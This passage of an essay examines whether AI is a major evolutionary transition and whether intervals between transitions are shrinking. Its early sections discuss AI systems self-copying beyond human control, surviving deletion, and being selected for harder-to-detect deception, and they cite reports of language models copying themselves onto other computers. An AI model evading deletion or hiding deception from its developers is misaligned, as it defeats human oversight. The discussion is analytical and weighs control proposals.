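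Even breeding AI may not be safe, because developers select for cognitive ability, which might help a system to deceive them, whereas farmers have mostly selected for traits such as milk yield, which do not help a cow to escape. The three researchers also warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will favor whatever evades it, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. They conclude that people must keep complete, centralized control over the copying of AI.

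A simple example shows why they worry. Suppose security teams delete 99% of a program's unauthorized copies in each round of copying. If they delete only 98% of a variant's copies, twice the share of its copies survives each round. After ten rounds, the ratio of variant to original copies will have grown about 1,000-fold.

But control does not have to be perfect, as the same example shows. If each program makes 20 copies before it stops working, the original leaves 0.2 survivors on average and the variant 0.4, so both die out. The population survives only if a variant that leaves more than one survivor on average appears before the others die out. Good control makes that less likely, partly because it leaves fewer copies in which a new variant could arise.

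The researchers expect an efficient self-copying system to end up taking resources that people need. Sherwin (2024), in *Pan-Evo*, is more hopeful and suggests that humans and AI might do little harm to each other because the environments that suit them best are very different. That could be true eventually, but data centers now compete with people for land and electricity.

### Is AI domesticated?

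The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that wild AI would be dangerous but thinks we are further from it than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest. He explains his view in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and later put the objection in a letter to *PNAS*. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Selection does not always produce selfish creatures. The result depends on what the selection favors and who controls reproduction.
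2. Evolution can be more or less Darwinian. It becomes less so as intelligent agents direct it towards goals of their own.
3. People currently decide which AI systems to build, copy and discard, and they can select for traits such as obedience.
4. AI is therefore more like a domesticated animal than a wild one, and it need not become selfish even if companies compete fiercely.

People decide which AI models to keep, but that does not mean they get only the traits they want. Rye probably began as a weed in wheat fields. Farmers controlled which plants reproduced, but by removing the rye they could recognize, they favored rye that looked like wheat. If developers discard every model they catch deceiving them, they may similarly favor models whose deception is harder to detect.

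Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that complex AI systems have to be judged by their behavior, and that tests of behavior can miss a rare but catastrophic failure. For example, if a system fails once in a million uses, 100,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing the failure.

They also say that the ecosystem setting may be close. AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and language models have broken into other computers and copied themselves there. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but think they could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

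Their remaining arguments are weaker. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which people should not wait for full scientific certainty before taking cost-effective steps against serious or irreversible harm. This may justify regulating AI, but it is not evidence that a transition is near. They also find it alarming that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks shares their concern, but his agreement is not independent support because they draw on his work in their argument.

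Boudry is probably right about most AI systems today, but his critics are right that domestication may not last. They disagree largely about how close AI is to sustaining itself, and neither side offers a way to measure that.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, try to fill this gap. They would assess the whole system around an AI model for five properties:

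- It can start new copies of itself.
- Changes to its prompts, memory, tools or code persist in later copies.
- It has ways to produce variation, such as rewriting its code or merging models.
- Something favors some variants over others, such as test scores, sales or avoiding detection.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

Rana and Singh also want developers to keep records of each system's ancestry, including its memory and any models merged into it. Their thresholds include bans on acquiring cloud computers autonomously and deploying copies without supervision. They would require developers to be able to revoke an agent's permission to run, and to test in advance that it can be shut down.

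These rules are sensible, but most are prohibitions, so they would not show whether a system that broke one was about to die out or spread. Epidemiologists answer a similar question about a disease by estimating how many people each patient infects. The equivalent for AI would be the average number of surviving unauthorized copies that each copy produces, and a value above one would be a clear warning.

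### Could people and AI become one individual?

An AI population that escaped human control would not meet the individuality criterion, because it would be a new kind of organism rather than a union of existing ones. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, considers whether a person and an AI device could form such a union.

For natural selection to act on pairs, the pairs must vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. Rainey proposes that outside circumstances can impose these properties on a partnership that has not evolved them, which he calls ecological scaffolding. In an experiment that illustrates this, researchers put equal numbers of red and green fluorescent bacteria in 60 small wells. Every two days they chose 30 of the communities and used two samples of about 100 cells from each to start 60 new ones. When they chose at random,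 the faster-growing green cells had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to an even mixture, both colors survived.

The cells could not reproduce as a pair, so the researchers did it for them. Rainey thinks human institutions could do the same for people and AI. Suppose a society required everyone to carry an AI device and gave each child a device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. Families would then pass on combinations of genes and algorithms, and if some combinations led to more children, selection would act on the combinations. Over time, people and devices might come to depend on each other so much that the rules were no longer needed.

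He considers such transitions possible very soon, but this is doubtful because millions of people get the same AI models from the same few companies, so the models differ little between families, and children have no particular reason to inherit their parents' version. Selection through human births is also slow. With 25-year generations, a combination that gave its carriers a 1% advantage would take more than 11,000 years to spread from 1% to 50% of people. Even a 50% advantage would take about 280 years, and software changes far faster.

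In 2025, Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg compared a possible union of humans and AI with the origin of the eukaryotic cell. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes their idea as still speculative. An important difference is that the ancestors of the nucleus and the mitochondrion were separate living lineages, while people made AI.

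Rainey (2026) takes up this difference in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, proposing that a lineage can produce a new component from within itself and later form a larger individual with it. Transmissible cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish show that the first part is possible. They began as an animal's own cells but now spread from one animal to another and evolve as separate lineages. These cancers harm their hosts, but in laboratory experiments with bacteria, mutants that at first exploited a group have become part of how the group reproduces.

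Rainey describes three ways in which people and AI could become linked:

| Route | What reproduces? | Could it create a new individual? |
|---|---|---|
| AI persists as infrastructure and influences human evolution | People | Not by itself |
| AI forms its own evolving lineages and becomes a partner of people | People and AI, at first separately | Yes, if their reproduction becomes linked |
| Children inherit AI systems derived from their parents' | The human–AI pair | Yes |

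Rainey places today's large language models in the first group, describing them as "persistence without descent". Developers retrain them and keep the improvements, but the systems do not reproduce independently. Families pass on devices, accounts and settings, which is a little like the third route, but he counts this as ordinary cultural transmission for now.

Businesses might provide a faster version. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, someone could copy that system to start a new company that closely resembled the first. Competition would then favor the combinations of people and AI that produced the most successful offspring companies. Franchises already do something similar with manuals and training, though AI could make the copies more faithful. But even if companies evolved this way, employees could still leave and have children independently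 of the company, so they would not meet the individuality criterion as strictly as cells in a body do.

If people and AI formed a new individual, people might not control it. Rainey points out that the bacterium inside the first eukaryotic cells lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. Evolutionary theory doesn't rule out the same happening to people, even though they made AI.

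Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, distinguishes five levels of integration between people and AI, from occasional use of a tool to a shared system of memory and thought. He considers the fifth level "not established". He also notes that people and AI could think together more and more closely without becoming a new unit of selection.

### Testing AI against both criteria

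AI already has heritable variation. Agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine modify their own code and pass the changes on. Rana and Singh also cite Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its prompt, skills and memory while it works, though these changes are heritable only if later copies keep them.

AI is only partly able to reproduce without people. The cases that Müller and colleagues cite show that AI systems can make copies, but not that a population can maintain itself for long. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they replicate completely without human help. That standard is too strict for evolution in general, because viruses evolve very well although they cannot build the cells they need. AI could likewise spread through computers that people built, but it would then depend on people to maintain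 those computers, pay for the electricity and not remove it.

Selection is also partly outside human control. Some systems automatically select among their own variants, though people usually set the target. Competition between AI companies is harder to classify because no one controls the whole market, but people still decide which products to buy and which models to keep running.

AI meets the information criterion if the criterion is read literally, because copying a model's weights transmits learned skills in a way that neither genes nor language can. But the criterion applies to living things, and AI models do not clearly qualify as living while people control nearly all their reproduction. People who use the models still pass on their own knowledge mainly by language.

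AI does not meet the individuality criterion, because people can have children without AI and developers can copy an AI model without copying its users. This would not necessarily exclude AI from the 1995 list, which includes language, but it would exclude AI from Herron's list.

AI is therefore a more serious candidate than digital storage but not yet a completed transition. Adding it to the list only because it is powerful would be inconsistent, since photosynthesis and eyes do not qualify on that basis.

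### Naming a transition while it is happening

Biologists recognized the earlier transitions by what followed them. About 2.2 billion years ago, an observer might have found a bacterium living inside another cell, but nothing about that partnership would have shown that its descendants would include every animal and plant. Many bacteria live inside other cells today, and hardly any of these partnerships has led to anything like a eukaryote.

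People could miss a transition happening now for a similar reason. Rainey suggests that AI's role would be easy to overlook because AI first appeared as a tool. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* asks how anyone could assess guesses about a larger individual that is only beginning to emerge, especially if people would be its parts.

People tend to overrate the events of their own time, as Modis's acquaintance did with Facebook, and this may be more common than underrating them. The everyday examples of people's cooperation with digital technology that Gillings and colleagues cite show only that the technology is useful. People also came to depend on writing and electricity, and neither is on the biological lists of major transitions.

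The two criteria are useful because they concern how something reproduces and passes on information, which people can study before they know its long-term effects. The evidence for AI as a transition would be much stronger if a population of AI systems maintained itself for years despite serious attempts to remove it, while accumulating changes that nobody had chosen. The evidence for a transition uniting people and AI would be that neither could reproduce without the other any longer.

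Until something like this happens, the transition has no completion date. Its start could be the first programmable electronic computers in the 1940s or the first agents that rewrote their own code. Digital storage spread between those two events, growing from less than 1% of the world's stored information in the mid-1980s to more than 99% by 2016. The choice of start date barely affects the spacing of the transitions, because all these dates fall within a century and language is probably at least 100,000 years old. Counting the transition at all has a much larger effect, since it would add a very short interval to the end of the list.

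## Whether the intervals shrink

Under one reasonable choice of dates, each interval between transitions is shorter than the one before. Cells, chromosomes and the genetic code are treated as a single event, complete by the time of the last universal common ancestor (LUCA). The eukaryotic cell is dated to the last eukaryotic common ancestor (LECA), multicellularity to the common ancestor of living animals, and language to a round figure of 200,000 years ago.

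| From | To | Interval | Interval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cells with the code, 4.2 Ga | Eukaryotic cell, 1.75 Ga | 2.45 Gyr | – |
| Eukaryotic cell, 1.75 Ga | Animals, 0.70 Ga | 1.05 Gyr | 0.43 |
| Animals, 0.70 Ga | Insect societies, 0.15 Ga | 0.55 Gyr | 0.52 |
| Insect societies, 0.15 Ga | Language, 0.0002 Ga | 0.15 Gyr | 0.27 |

If the transitions are not accelerating, all 24 orders of four intervals are equally likely, so the order from longest to shortest would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Many scientists would call that statistically significant, but the figure holds only if someone chose the transitions and their dates before looking at the intervals.

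The lengths of the intervals point to a similar conclusion. If each interval is random and its expected length changes by the same factor after every event, a factor of 0.41 fits these four intervals best. It makes them about 5.5 times as probable as the best-fitting constant rate does. This is modest evidence, because a constant rate is the case where the factor is one, so a model that can adjust the factor will never fit worse.

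### Changing one choice at a time

The next table changes one choice in each row and leaves the other dates alone.

| Change | Intervals in Gyr | Does each interval shrink? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.45, 1.05, 0.55, 0.15 | Yes |
| LUCA at 3.9 Ga | 2.15, 1.05, 0.55, 0.15 | Yes |
| Cells, chromosomes and code at 4.4, 4.3 and 4.2 Ga | 0.10, 0.10, 2.45, 1.05, 0.55, 0.15 | No |
| Eukaryotic cell at 2.9 Ga, when the host lineage split off | 1.30, 2.20, 0.55, 0.15 | No |
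| Eukaryotic cell at 2.2 Ga, when the partnership began | 2.00, 1.50, 0.55, 0.15 | Yes |
| LECA at 1.2 Ga | 3.00, 0.50, 0.55, 0.15 | No |
| Multicellularity at 1.64 Ga, the first simple fossils | 2.45, 0.11, 1.49, 0.15 | No |
| Multicellularity at 1.05 Ga, red algae | 2.45, 0.70, 0.90, 0.15 | No |
| Multicellularity at 0.47 Ga, land plants | 2.45, 1.28, 0.32, 0.15 | Yes |
| Plastids added at 1.5 Ga | 2.45, 0.25, 0.80, 0.55, 0.15 | No |
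| Nervous systems added at 0.6 Ga | 2.45, 1.05, 0.10, 0.45, 0.15 | No |
| Language removed | 2.45, 1.05, 0.55 | Yes |
| Insect societies removed, leaving the human line | 2.45, 1.05, 0.70 | Yes |

Ordinary dating errors have little effect on whether the intervals shrink. If the other dates stay fixed, the intervals still shrink with any date for the eukaryotic cell between 2.45 and 1.25 Ga, or any date for multicellularity between 0.95 and 0.30 Ga. The second range includes the ages of the oldest accepted animal fossils and the oldest clock dates for animals discussed earlier. The pattern also holds for any age of insect societies up to 350 Myr, and the date of language makes almost no difference.

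The choice of events matters much more. Nobody can date the origins of cells, chromosomes and the code separately, so the dates of 4.4, 4.3 and 4.2 Ga are only an illustration, but they fit the limits set by the first oceans and LUCA. With those dates, the best-fitting factor rises from 0.41 to 1.03, which means no acceleration. The six intervals are about 4.6 times less probable if the expected interval halves each time than if the rate is constant.

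None of the four published lists compared earlier has intervals that shrink at every step when used in full, because each has at least two entries from before LUCA. Treating those entries as one event removes the short early intervals, which are the best evidence against acceleration.

Adding plastids also breaks the run of shrinking intervals, whatever their date. They would split the 1.05 Gyr between LECA and animals into two intervals, and both would have to be longer than the 0.55 Gyr that followed, which would require more than 1.1 Gyr. Adding nervous systems would preserve the run only if they appeared between 425 and 300 Ma, but animals already had them in the Cambrian.

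Insect societies provide most of the evidence for acceleration. Without them, the three remaining intervals still shrink, but chance would produce that order one time in six. The intervals are then only 1.5 times as probable under the best accelerating model as under a constant rate.

The original list is inconsistent because it has to leave the human line to include insects. Either way of making it consistent weakens the case that the intervals shrink. With the first known origin of every transition, the intervals no longer shrink each time, and following only human ancestors leaves weak evidence that they do.

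### Why 1 in 24 is too impressive

An analyst who tries several lists has several chances to find a run of shrinking intervals. If events happened at a constant rate, at least one of ten unrelated lists of five events would still show four shrinking intervals about 35% of the time. The versions in the table share most of their dates, so the true figure is between 4%, the chance for a single list, and 35%. Calculating it exactly would require knowing which lists people would have been willing to accept.

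Missing events can also create the appearance of acceleration. For three successive events from a constant-rate process, the second interval has a 50% chance of being shorter than the first. If the list instead omits one event between the first two, its first interval is two intervals joined together, and the chance rises to 75%. People are more likely to miss or merge old transitions than recent ones, because fewer fossils and side branches survive to show the separate stages.

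A further difficulty is that language, the last transition on the list, was bound to look recent, however fast or slowly the earlier ones came. Only a species with language can draw up such a list, and humans did so within a few hundred thousand years of acquiring language, which is almost no time on a geological scale.

A recent date for language does not by itself make the interval before it short. In a constant-rate process, the time from the latest event to the present is on average as long as any other interval. The bias appears when people add more than one event from their own recent past. If we add AI after language, for example, the new interval is at most 0.0002 Gyr and is certain to be the shortest. The apparent odds of the intervals shrinking in order by chance then fall from 1 in 24 to 1 in 120, although adding AI gives no evidence about the pace of evolution during the previous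 4 Gyr.

### Published tests

The closest published test, De Castro and McShea's *Applying the Prigogine view of dissipative systems to the major transitions* (2022), uses the individuality criterion and dates the first organism at each of four levels of nesting: the first bacteria at about 3.8 Ga, the eukaryotic cell at 1.8 Ga, the first multicellular individual at 1 Ga, and the first colony of multicellular animals at 0.48 Ga. The colony belonged to the bryozoans, small sea animals whose colonies have members specialized for feeding, reproduction or defense.

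The intervals were about 2,000, 800 and 500 Myr. De Castro and McShea conclude that the acceleration is "quite robust", because it held under every alternative reading of the fossils that they tried. They also note that multicellularity and colonies each evolved several times, always after a shorter interval than the one before the eukaryotic cell.

De Castro and McShea's list is more consistent than one that goes from animals to termites, because it uses the first example of every level. But it has only three intervals, which would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The result also depends on what counts as a multicellular individual. If the simple fossils from 1.64 Ga qualify, the intervals become roughly 2,000, 160 and 1,160 Myr. De Castro and McShea could reasonably reply that a plain thread of cells is not an individual, and using the red algae of 1.05 Ga instead would preserve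 their result.

They acknowledge that four unrelated events might have produced the pattern by chance. They reply mainly that a finer scale shows the same curve with nine points. McShea explains in *Three Provocative Patterns in Hierarchical Evolution* that this scale divides each of the four levels into three minor ones. For instance, a colony of bacteria with a division of labor ranks above a single bacterium but below a eukaryotic cell.

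The extra points help less than one would expect from their number. McShea himself advises treating the data skeptically and reports that some higher levels appeared before lower ones. Intermediate forms are also hard to recognize among very old fossils, so the early part of the curve may be missing some steps.

The trend also seems to have stopped. *Three puzzles in hierarchical evolution* (McShea and Changizi, 2003) describes the acceleration as lasting at least until the early Phanerozoic, the eon that began 540 Ma. In de Castro and McShea's series, each wait between levels was 0.4 to 0.65 times as long as the one before. If that had continued, a fifth level would have appeared between about 270 and 140 Ma. Their list contains no fifth level, although the time since the first bryozoan colonies is nearly as long as the wait between the first multicellular individual and those colonies.

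*Phylogenetic Tests of Directional Bias in Hierarchical Evolution* considers the major transitions too few for a rigorous statistical test and examines smaller changes instead. The green alga *Volvox*, for example, has two types of cell, while its relative *Gonium* has one. The study used family trees to estimate how often lineages gained or lost this kind of organization. Most of its analyses found no significant difference between the two rates, and in several groups losses were more common. This is evidence against a general tendency towards higher levels, though small changes within a level may follow different rules from the transition to a new one.

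Other researchers have tested the dates against even spacing. Watson (2008), in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*, calculated when each step should happen in the hard-steps model. He found the model consistent with some of the major transitions and guessed that there had been four hard steps.

McCabe and Lucas (2011), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Life in the Galaxy*, repeated the exercise with seven of the eight transitions from 1995, leaving out insect societies. Their dates give intervals of 0.2, 0.1, 1.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 1.2 Gyr, which do not shrink steadily. For each step, they calculated the probability that it would happen by its actual date. With seven hard steps, the probabilities ranged from 3% to 33%, so every step came earlier than the model typically predicts. When they combined the three earliest transitions into one, leaving five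 steps, the range was 27% to 70%.

McCabe and Lucas prefer five steps because they treat 50% for every step as a perfect fit. But a history that followed the model would miss 50% by an average of 25 percentage points per step. The five-step version misses by 14, less than the model predicts, and the seven-step version by 32, only slightly more than it predicts. The early cluster is a more serious problem for the seven-step version than its average miss.

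Carter also adjusted the time available, as did McCabe and Lucas. Carter assumed a habitable period of nearly 6 Gyr because it gave the best fit. McCabe and Lucas could make seven steps fit well if life had been able to begin elsewhere at 6 Ga, before the Earth formed, and had later reached Earth. A good fit that depends on such adjustments is only weak evidence for a model.

A different approach assumes a constant ratio between successive intervals. *Scale relativity and fractal space-time* (2008) describes fits of this kind to "evolutionary leaps" in separate lineages, each with its own ratio and critical date. The same formula allows intervals to shrink, grow or stay equal. With two adjustable numbers for each lineage, a good fit to a short series is not surprising. The choice of leaps also raises the same problem as the choice of milestones in Kurzweil's list.

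### Which explanations fit?

The dates rule out few explanations. They count most clearly against the idea that all the early transitions were hard steps and that life was robust throughout. As calculated earlier, if there were six hard steps, the first three would occur within 500 Myr of the first oceans only about 1% of the time. Fewer hard steps, rising catastrophe risk, environmental gating and feedback that began after LUCA can all produce something like the observed intervals.

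#### Hard steps

A smaller number of hard steps fits the human line very well. One possibility is four steps, completed by LUCA, LECA, the first animals and language. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* dates the first oceans to about 4.4 Ga and estimates that the biosphere will last another 0.9 Gyr. The four dates divide this 5.3 Gyr span into five intervals, and the table compares their lengths with the averages for random dates.

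| Piece | Average for four hard steps | Human line |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.21 Gyr | 0.20 Gyr, oceans to LUCA |
| Second shortest | 0.48 Gyr | 0.70 Gyr, animals to language |
| Middle | 0.83 Gyr | 0.90 Gyr, time left |
| Second longest | 1.36 Gyr | 1.05 Gyr, LECA to animals |
| Longest | 2.42 Gyr | 2.45 Gyr, LUCA to LECA |

A long interval followed by two shorter ones therefore needs no special cause. But the close match does not show that the steps were hard, because the intervals would look much the same if each step had typically taken about a billion years. Simple multicellularity also evolved easily, which makes it doubtful that every step on this list was hard.

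The biosphere's remaining lifetime is also uncertain. Mills and colleagues cite estimates of 1.0–1.9 Gyr, while *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025) predicts that plants will run short of carbon dioxide and the biosphere will collapse in about 0.1 Gyr. If this is right, four hard steps would leave observers with so little time in only about 9% of cases.

According to *New Hard Steps Results*, the statistician David Aldous extended the prediction of similar intervals beyond the simplest model, to steps whose chance of success grows roughly in proportion to the time already spent on them and to histories that could have taken many different paths. A step can therefore become easier over time and still be hard, and the intervals between such steps would not tend to shrink.

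#### Catastrophes

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's model, in which complex life is easier to destroy than simple life, predicts shrinking intervals on the human line. In their main example the last interval averages about 0.2 Gyr, but the actual interval between animals and language was 0.70 Gyr. A smaller rise in risk would fit better, but a hard-steps model without any catastrophes already fits. Their model can also explain the cluster before LUCA if early life was fragile. This flexibility makes the model difficult to refute from dates alone. Independent evidence of how often such catastrophes happen would be a much better test.

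Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall also examined a stricter idea called neocatastrophism. On this view, no step was hard, but disasters such as gamma-ray bursts (intense flashes of radiation from space) kept undoing evolution's progress until they became rarer. In their model, each step takes about a tenth of the planet's habitable lifetime. Without disasters, intelligent life would evolve in time on about 97% of planets.

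Neocatastrophism fits the record badly. Gamma-ray bursts mainly harm life on land and in shallow water, so transitions in the ocean should have happened early, but eukaryotes took more than a billion years to appear. If disasters had been the main cause of delay, the fossils should also show animals recolonizing the land after repeated extinctions. Instead, vertebrates did not live on land until about 340 million years ago.

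#### Environmental gating

Gating makes no general prediction about whether intervals shrink, because their lengths should depend on when the planet changed. Researchers disagree about when oxygen rose. Wang and Li's dates for the three rises are almost evenly spaced, but if the second rise came at about 0.8 Ga instead of 1.4 Ga, the intervals between the rises would shrink. *The origin of eukaryotes and rise in complexity* links eukaryotes and greater complexity to the first of these rises. Its measure of complexity combines the numbers of cell types and genes with genome size, all reconstructed from the family tree of living species. This link supports a role for oxygen in one transition but does not explain the spacing of the rest.

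Hanson (2025), in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, objects that gating doesn't explain why the intervals between great changes are roughly equal to one another and to the time Earth has left. Hard steps predict this, whereas changes in the environment could have come at any pace.

The objection has some merit, but the coincidence is not very large. On the human line, 1.05, 0.70 and 0.9 Gyr are similar, but the interval from LUCA to LECA is more than twice as long as any of them. The estimates of the time left also differ nearly twentyfold. Hanson's comparison would be stronger if researchers agreed on both the list of transitions and the end date.

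#### Feedback

De Castro and McShea favor feedback. They argue that the usual models of evolutionary trends predict lengthening intervals. If lineages gain and lose levels at random, the highest level reached should rise with the square root of time. The times taken to reach one, two and three levels above the start would then be in the proportion 1:4:9, so the successive waits would be in the proportion 1:3:5. In earlier models that they cite, the maximum rises ever more slowly even with a constant bias towards higher levels.

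Larger organisms reproduce more slowly and have smaller populations, which should add to the slowing. From bacteria to vertebrates, generation times increase by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, and populations shrink by a factor of about a billion.

Chance could still reverse the expected order. If the waits were random with averages in the proportion 1:3:5, they would run from longest to shortest about 3% of the time, compared with 17% if the rate were constant. This makes De Castro and McShea's argument stronger than the 17% figure alone would, provided that slowing is the right expectation.

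They propose that each new level supplies more parts to combine, which gives evolution more ways to reach the next level. Four types of cell, for example, can be arranged three at a time in 64 ways. A colony can draw on whole animals, their cells and the bacteria that live with them, each already adapted to working with others. This is plausible, but most combinations may be useless. De Castro and McShea say that nobody has yet calculated whether the effect is large enough to outweigh the slower reproduction of large organisms.

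Feedback of this kind should have continued after animals appeared. In *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution during the middle Ediacaran*, Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly genes and bodies changed in animals and their relatives. Both rates rose through the Ediacaran, peaked by the earliest Cambrian and then fell. The origin of animals was therefore followed by a burst of evolution rather than a lasting acceleration. This does not refute feedback, because bodies can change faster without major transitions coming faster. However, no new level of nesting has appeared since the first bryozoan colonies.

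## What the biological list says about sequences that converge on a singularity

If the intervals between transitions keep shrinking by a constant ratio *r*, and the latest one lasted *d*, the time from the latest event to the singularity is

*dr* / (1 − *r*)

With a ratio of 0.4, the time remaining until the sequence converges is two thirds of the latest interval. The predicted date therefore depends mostly on how close together the last two events are. A list that ends with events a few decades apart converges within decades, whatever happened billions of years earlier.

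Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, fitted an equivalent formula to 19 events, from the origin of life to the information revolution of 1950:

*t<sub>n</sub>* = *t*\* − *T* / *α<sup>n</sup>*

Here *t<sub>n</sub>* is the date of event *n*, *t*\* is the date of the singularity, and *T* is the time from the first event to *t*\*. Each interval is *α* times shorter than the one before, so *r* is 1/*α*. The best fit gave an *α* of 2.67 ± 0.15, which makes *r* about 0.37, and a singularity in 2004 ± 15 years.

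The best-fitting ratio for the biological list was 0.41, almost the same as Panov's. The two lists still converge on dates about 100 Myr apart, because 13 of Panov's 19 events fall within the last 5 Myr and only one of the biological transitions does.

### Which of the published events changed inheritance?

*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) gives the fullest version of the milestones Kurzweil used, with 28 entries. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) dates the singularity to 2027 using Panov's list, so the change of method alone moved the date by 23 years.

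*Expansion and Integration Phases in the Major Stages of Big History* (LePoire 2019) divides history into three stages that began about 5 billion, 5 million and 5 thousand years ago. Each stage has its own store of information: DNA, the brain with language, and writing. Each contains six steps, each about a third as long as the one before. LePoire calls the dates rough approximations, and some fit the pattern better than they fit the evidence. For example, he puts the move to land at about 160 Ma, but vertebrates were living there by about 340 Ma. If each date, measured in years before the present, is a fixed fraction of the one before it, the dates must also converge on the present.

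Aunger (2007), in *A rigorous periodization of 'big' history*, objects that earlier writers picked events to fit a line they had already drawn. This may be unfair to Panov, who describes choosing events from the scientific literature, though he admits he had no exact method. Aunger's own 16 events each combine a new source of energy, a new form of organization and a new means of control.

The table shows which events on each list meet the information criterion. The last column keeps each author's dates but uses only the clear cases and their average ratio.

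| List | Clear cases | Cases that count only if storage outside the body does | Convergence from clear cases alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis, 28 events | Life, eukaryotes with sex, multicellular life, spoken language | Writing, printing, the Internet | In 2.6 Gyr |
| Panov, 19 events | Life, eukaryotes with multicellular life | Writing, printing, the information revolution | Too few events |
| LePoire, 18 steps | Prokaryotes, eukaryotes, multicellular life, language | Writing, printing, computers | In 0.3 Gyr |
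| Aunger, 16 events | Cells, complex cells, multicellular life, language | Writing, computers, digital media | In 1.5 Gyr |

No list has more than four clear cases, and none includes insect societies. Removing the other events moves the singularity from this century to hundreds of millions or billions of years from now. Each date in the last column rests on only three intervals, so the dates are not forecasts. But they show that the biological criterion excludes most of the events that put the singularity in this century, such as the Renaissance, the steam engine and the Cold War.

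Korotayev was impressed that his curves for the lists of Modis and Panov explained 99.9% of the variation in the rate of events. Much of that close fit comes from the range of the data, which runs from billions of years to decades. If the gap after each event on a list of this length were a random fraction of the time left before the singularity, a curve of the same kind would still explain about 97% of the variation. The real lists are more regular than random ones, but the regularity could come from how people divide up history, with a few events for each tenfold step back in time.

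### One added event

In the base case, the latest interval is the 150 Myr between insect societies and language. If *r* is 0.4, the next transition would come 60 Myr after language, and infinitely many would have to occur within 100 Myr of language, when the series converges. The twenty-first transition after language would follow the twentieth by less than a year, too little time for most animals to produce several generations, let alone evolve a new system of inheritance.

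In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024) attribute such infinities to treating time as continuous. In their model, new milestones arise from combinations of earlier ones, so the more there are, the faster new ones appear. With continuous time, the number of milestones becomes infinite on a particular date, but when the model advances in separate steps, the number grows explosively while remaining finite on every date. Real events are separate and take time, so even a correct model of acceleration need not imply a singularity.

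Suppose that digital technology is a major transition happening today. The latest interval is then the 0.2 Myr since language, and its ratio to the previous interval is about 0.0013. If that ratio continues, the series converges in 267 years. Accepting this one disputed event shortens the predicted time to the singularity by a factor of about 375,000.

The result also depends on which ratio we use.

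| List | Ratio used | Time to convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Without digital technology | 0.4 | 100 Myr |
| With it, keeping the old ratio | 0.4 | 133,000 years |
| With it, averaging all the ratios | 0.095 | 21,000 years |
| With it, using only the latest ratio | 0.0013 | 267 years |

The date of language hardly affected the earlier test, but it matters a great deal here. With the latest ratio, the sequence converges in 67 years if language dates to 0.1 Ma, and in about 27,000 years if it dates to 2 Ma.

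The same calculation would have failed in the past. If someone in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago had known the dates of the earlier transitions and added writing to the list, the formula would have predicted a singularity about 250 years later.

### Forecasts that have come due

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a similar curve to the human population and found that it would become infinite on November 13, 2026, if it kept growing as it had for the previous two millennia. The calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

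The forecast's margin of error has not yet run out, but world population stopped following the curve in the early 1970s. The curve gives nearly 20 billion people for 2016, when there were about 7.5 billion. Bellina and colleagues note that such forecasts also depend heavily on when someone makes them. From the population data available in their times, Charlemagne would have expected a singularity in 300 years and Napoleon in 30.

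It is unclear how much this failure bears on milestones. Korotayev thinks the two curves describe aspects of one process, and takes the slowdown in population growth as a sign that other kinds of change will slow too. Bellina and colleagues think the processes are different. The population itself follows one curve, while the rate of new milestones follows the other. On either view, the population curve had fitted for many centuries but stopped fitting within about a decade of its publication.

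Modis tested his milestones more directly. If they had kept accelerating exponentially, five new ones would have arrived between 2009 and 2021, each as important as the Internet or nuclear energy, but he counted none. He prefers an S-shaped curve, on which change is now at its fastest and the next milestones come in about 2033 and 2078. He suggests that the 2033 milestone could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and other fields.

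Modis made this count before the most recent progress in AI, and someone compiling the list today would have good reason to add AI. That would still be only one milestone, and the exponential curve predicted at least five. Adding AI would also require the compiler to judge what is important enough to count, which is the problem the biological criterion was meant to avoid.

### From past acceleration to AI

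Korotayev and LePoire, in *The Singularity in Big History*, mention the idea that today's rapid change continues a trend running through the whole history of the universe. As an argument for fast AI progress, it goes roughly as follows:

1. The events in the sequence are of one kind.
2. The intervals between them shrink by a regular factor.
3. One cause made them shrink.
4. That cause still acts, and now drives AI.
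5. AI will therefore progress extremely fast.

The biological list gives the best support for treating the events as one kind, because genes and language both changed how inheritance works. But AI only partly meets that criterion, and many events in the sequences that converge on this century don't meet it at all.

The evidence that the intervals shrink regularly is weak. The ratios in the base case are fairly similar, but the pattern disappears if we count the earliest transitions separately or add plastids. It also fails when extended backwards, because a ratio of 0.4 would make the interval before the first cells about 6 Gyr, longer than the Earth has existed. Panov gets a similar figure from his own list and proposes that the chemistry leading to life began on older planets, but a simpler explanation is that there was no constant ratio.

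Adding digital technology makes the series even less regular. With a ratio of 0.4, the next transition would come 60 Myr after language, but a transition today would come after only 1/300 of that time. Including digital technology therefore means giving up the regular pattern that was meant to be the basis for predicting the next transition.

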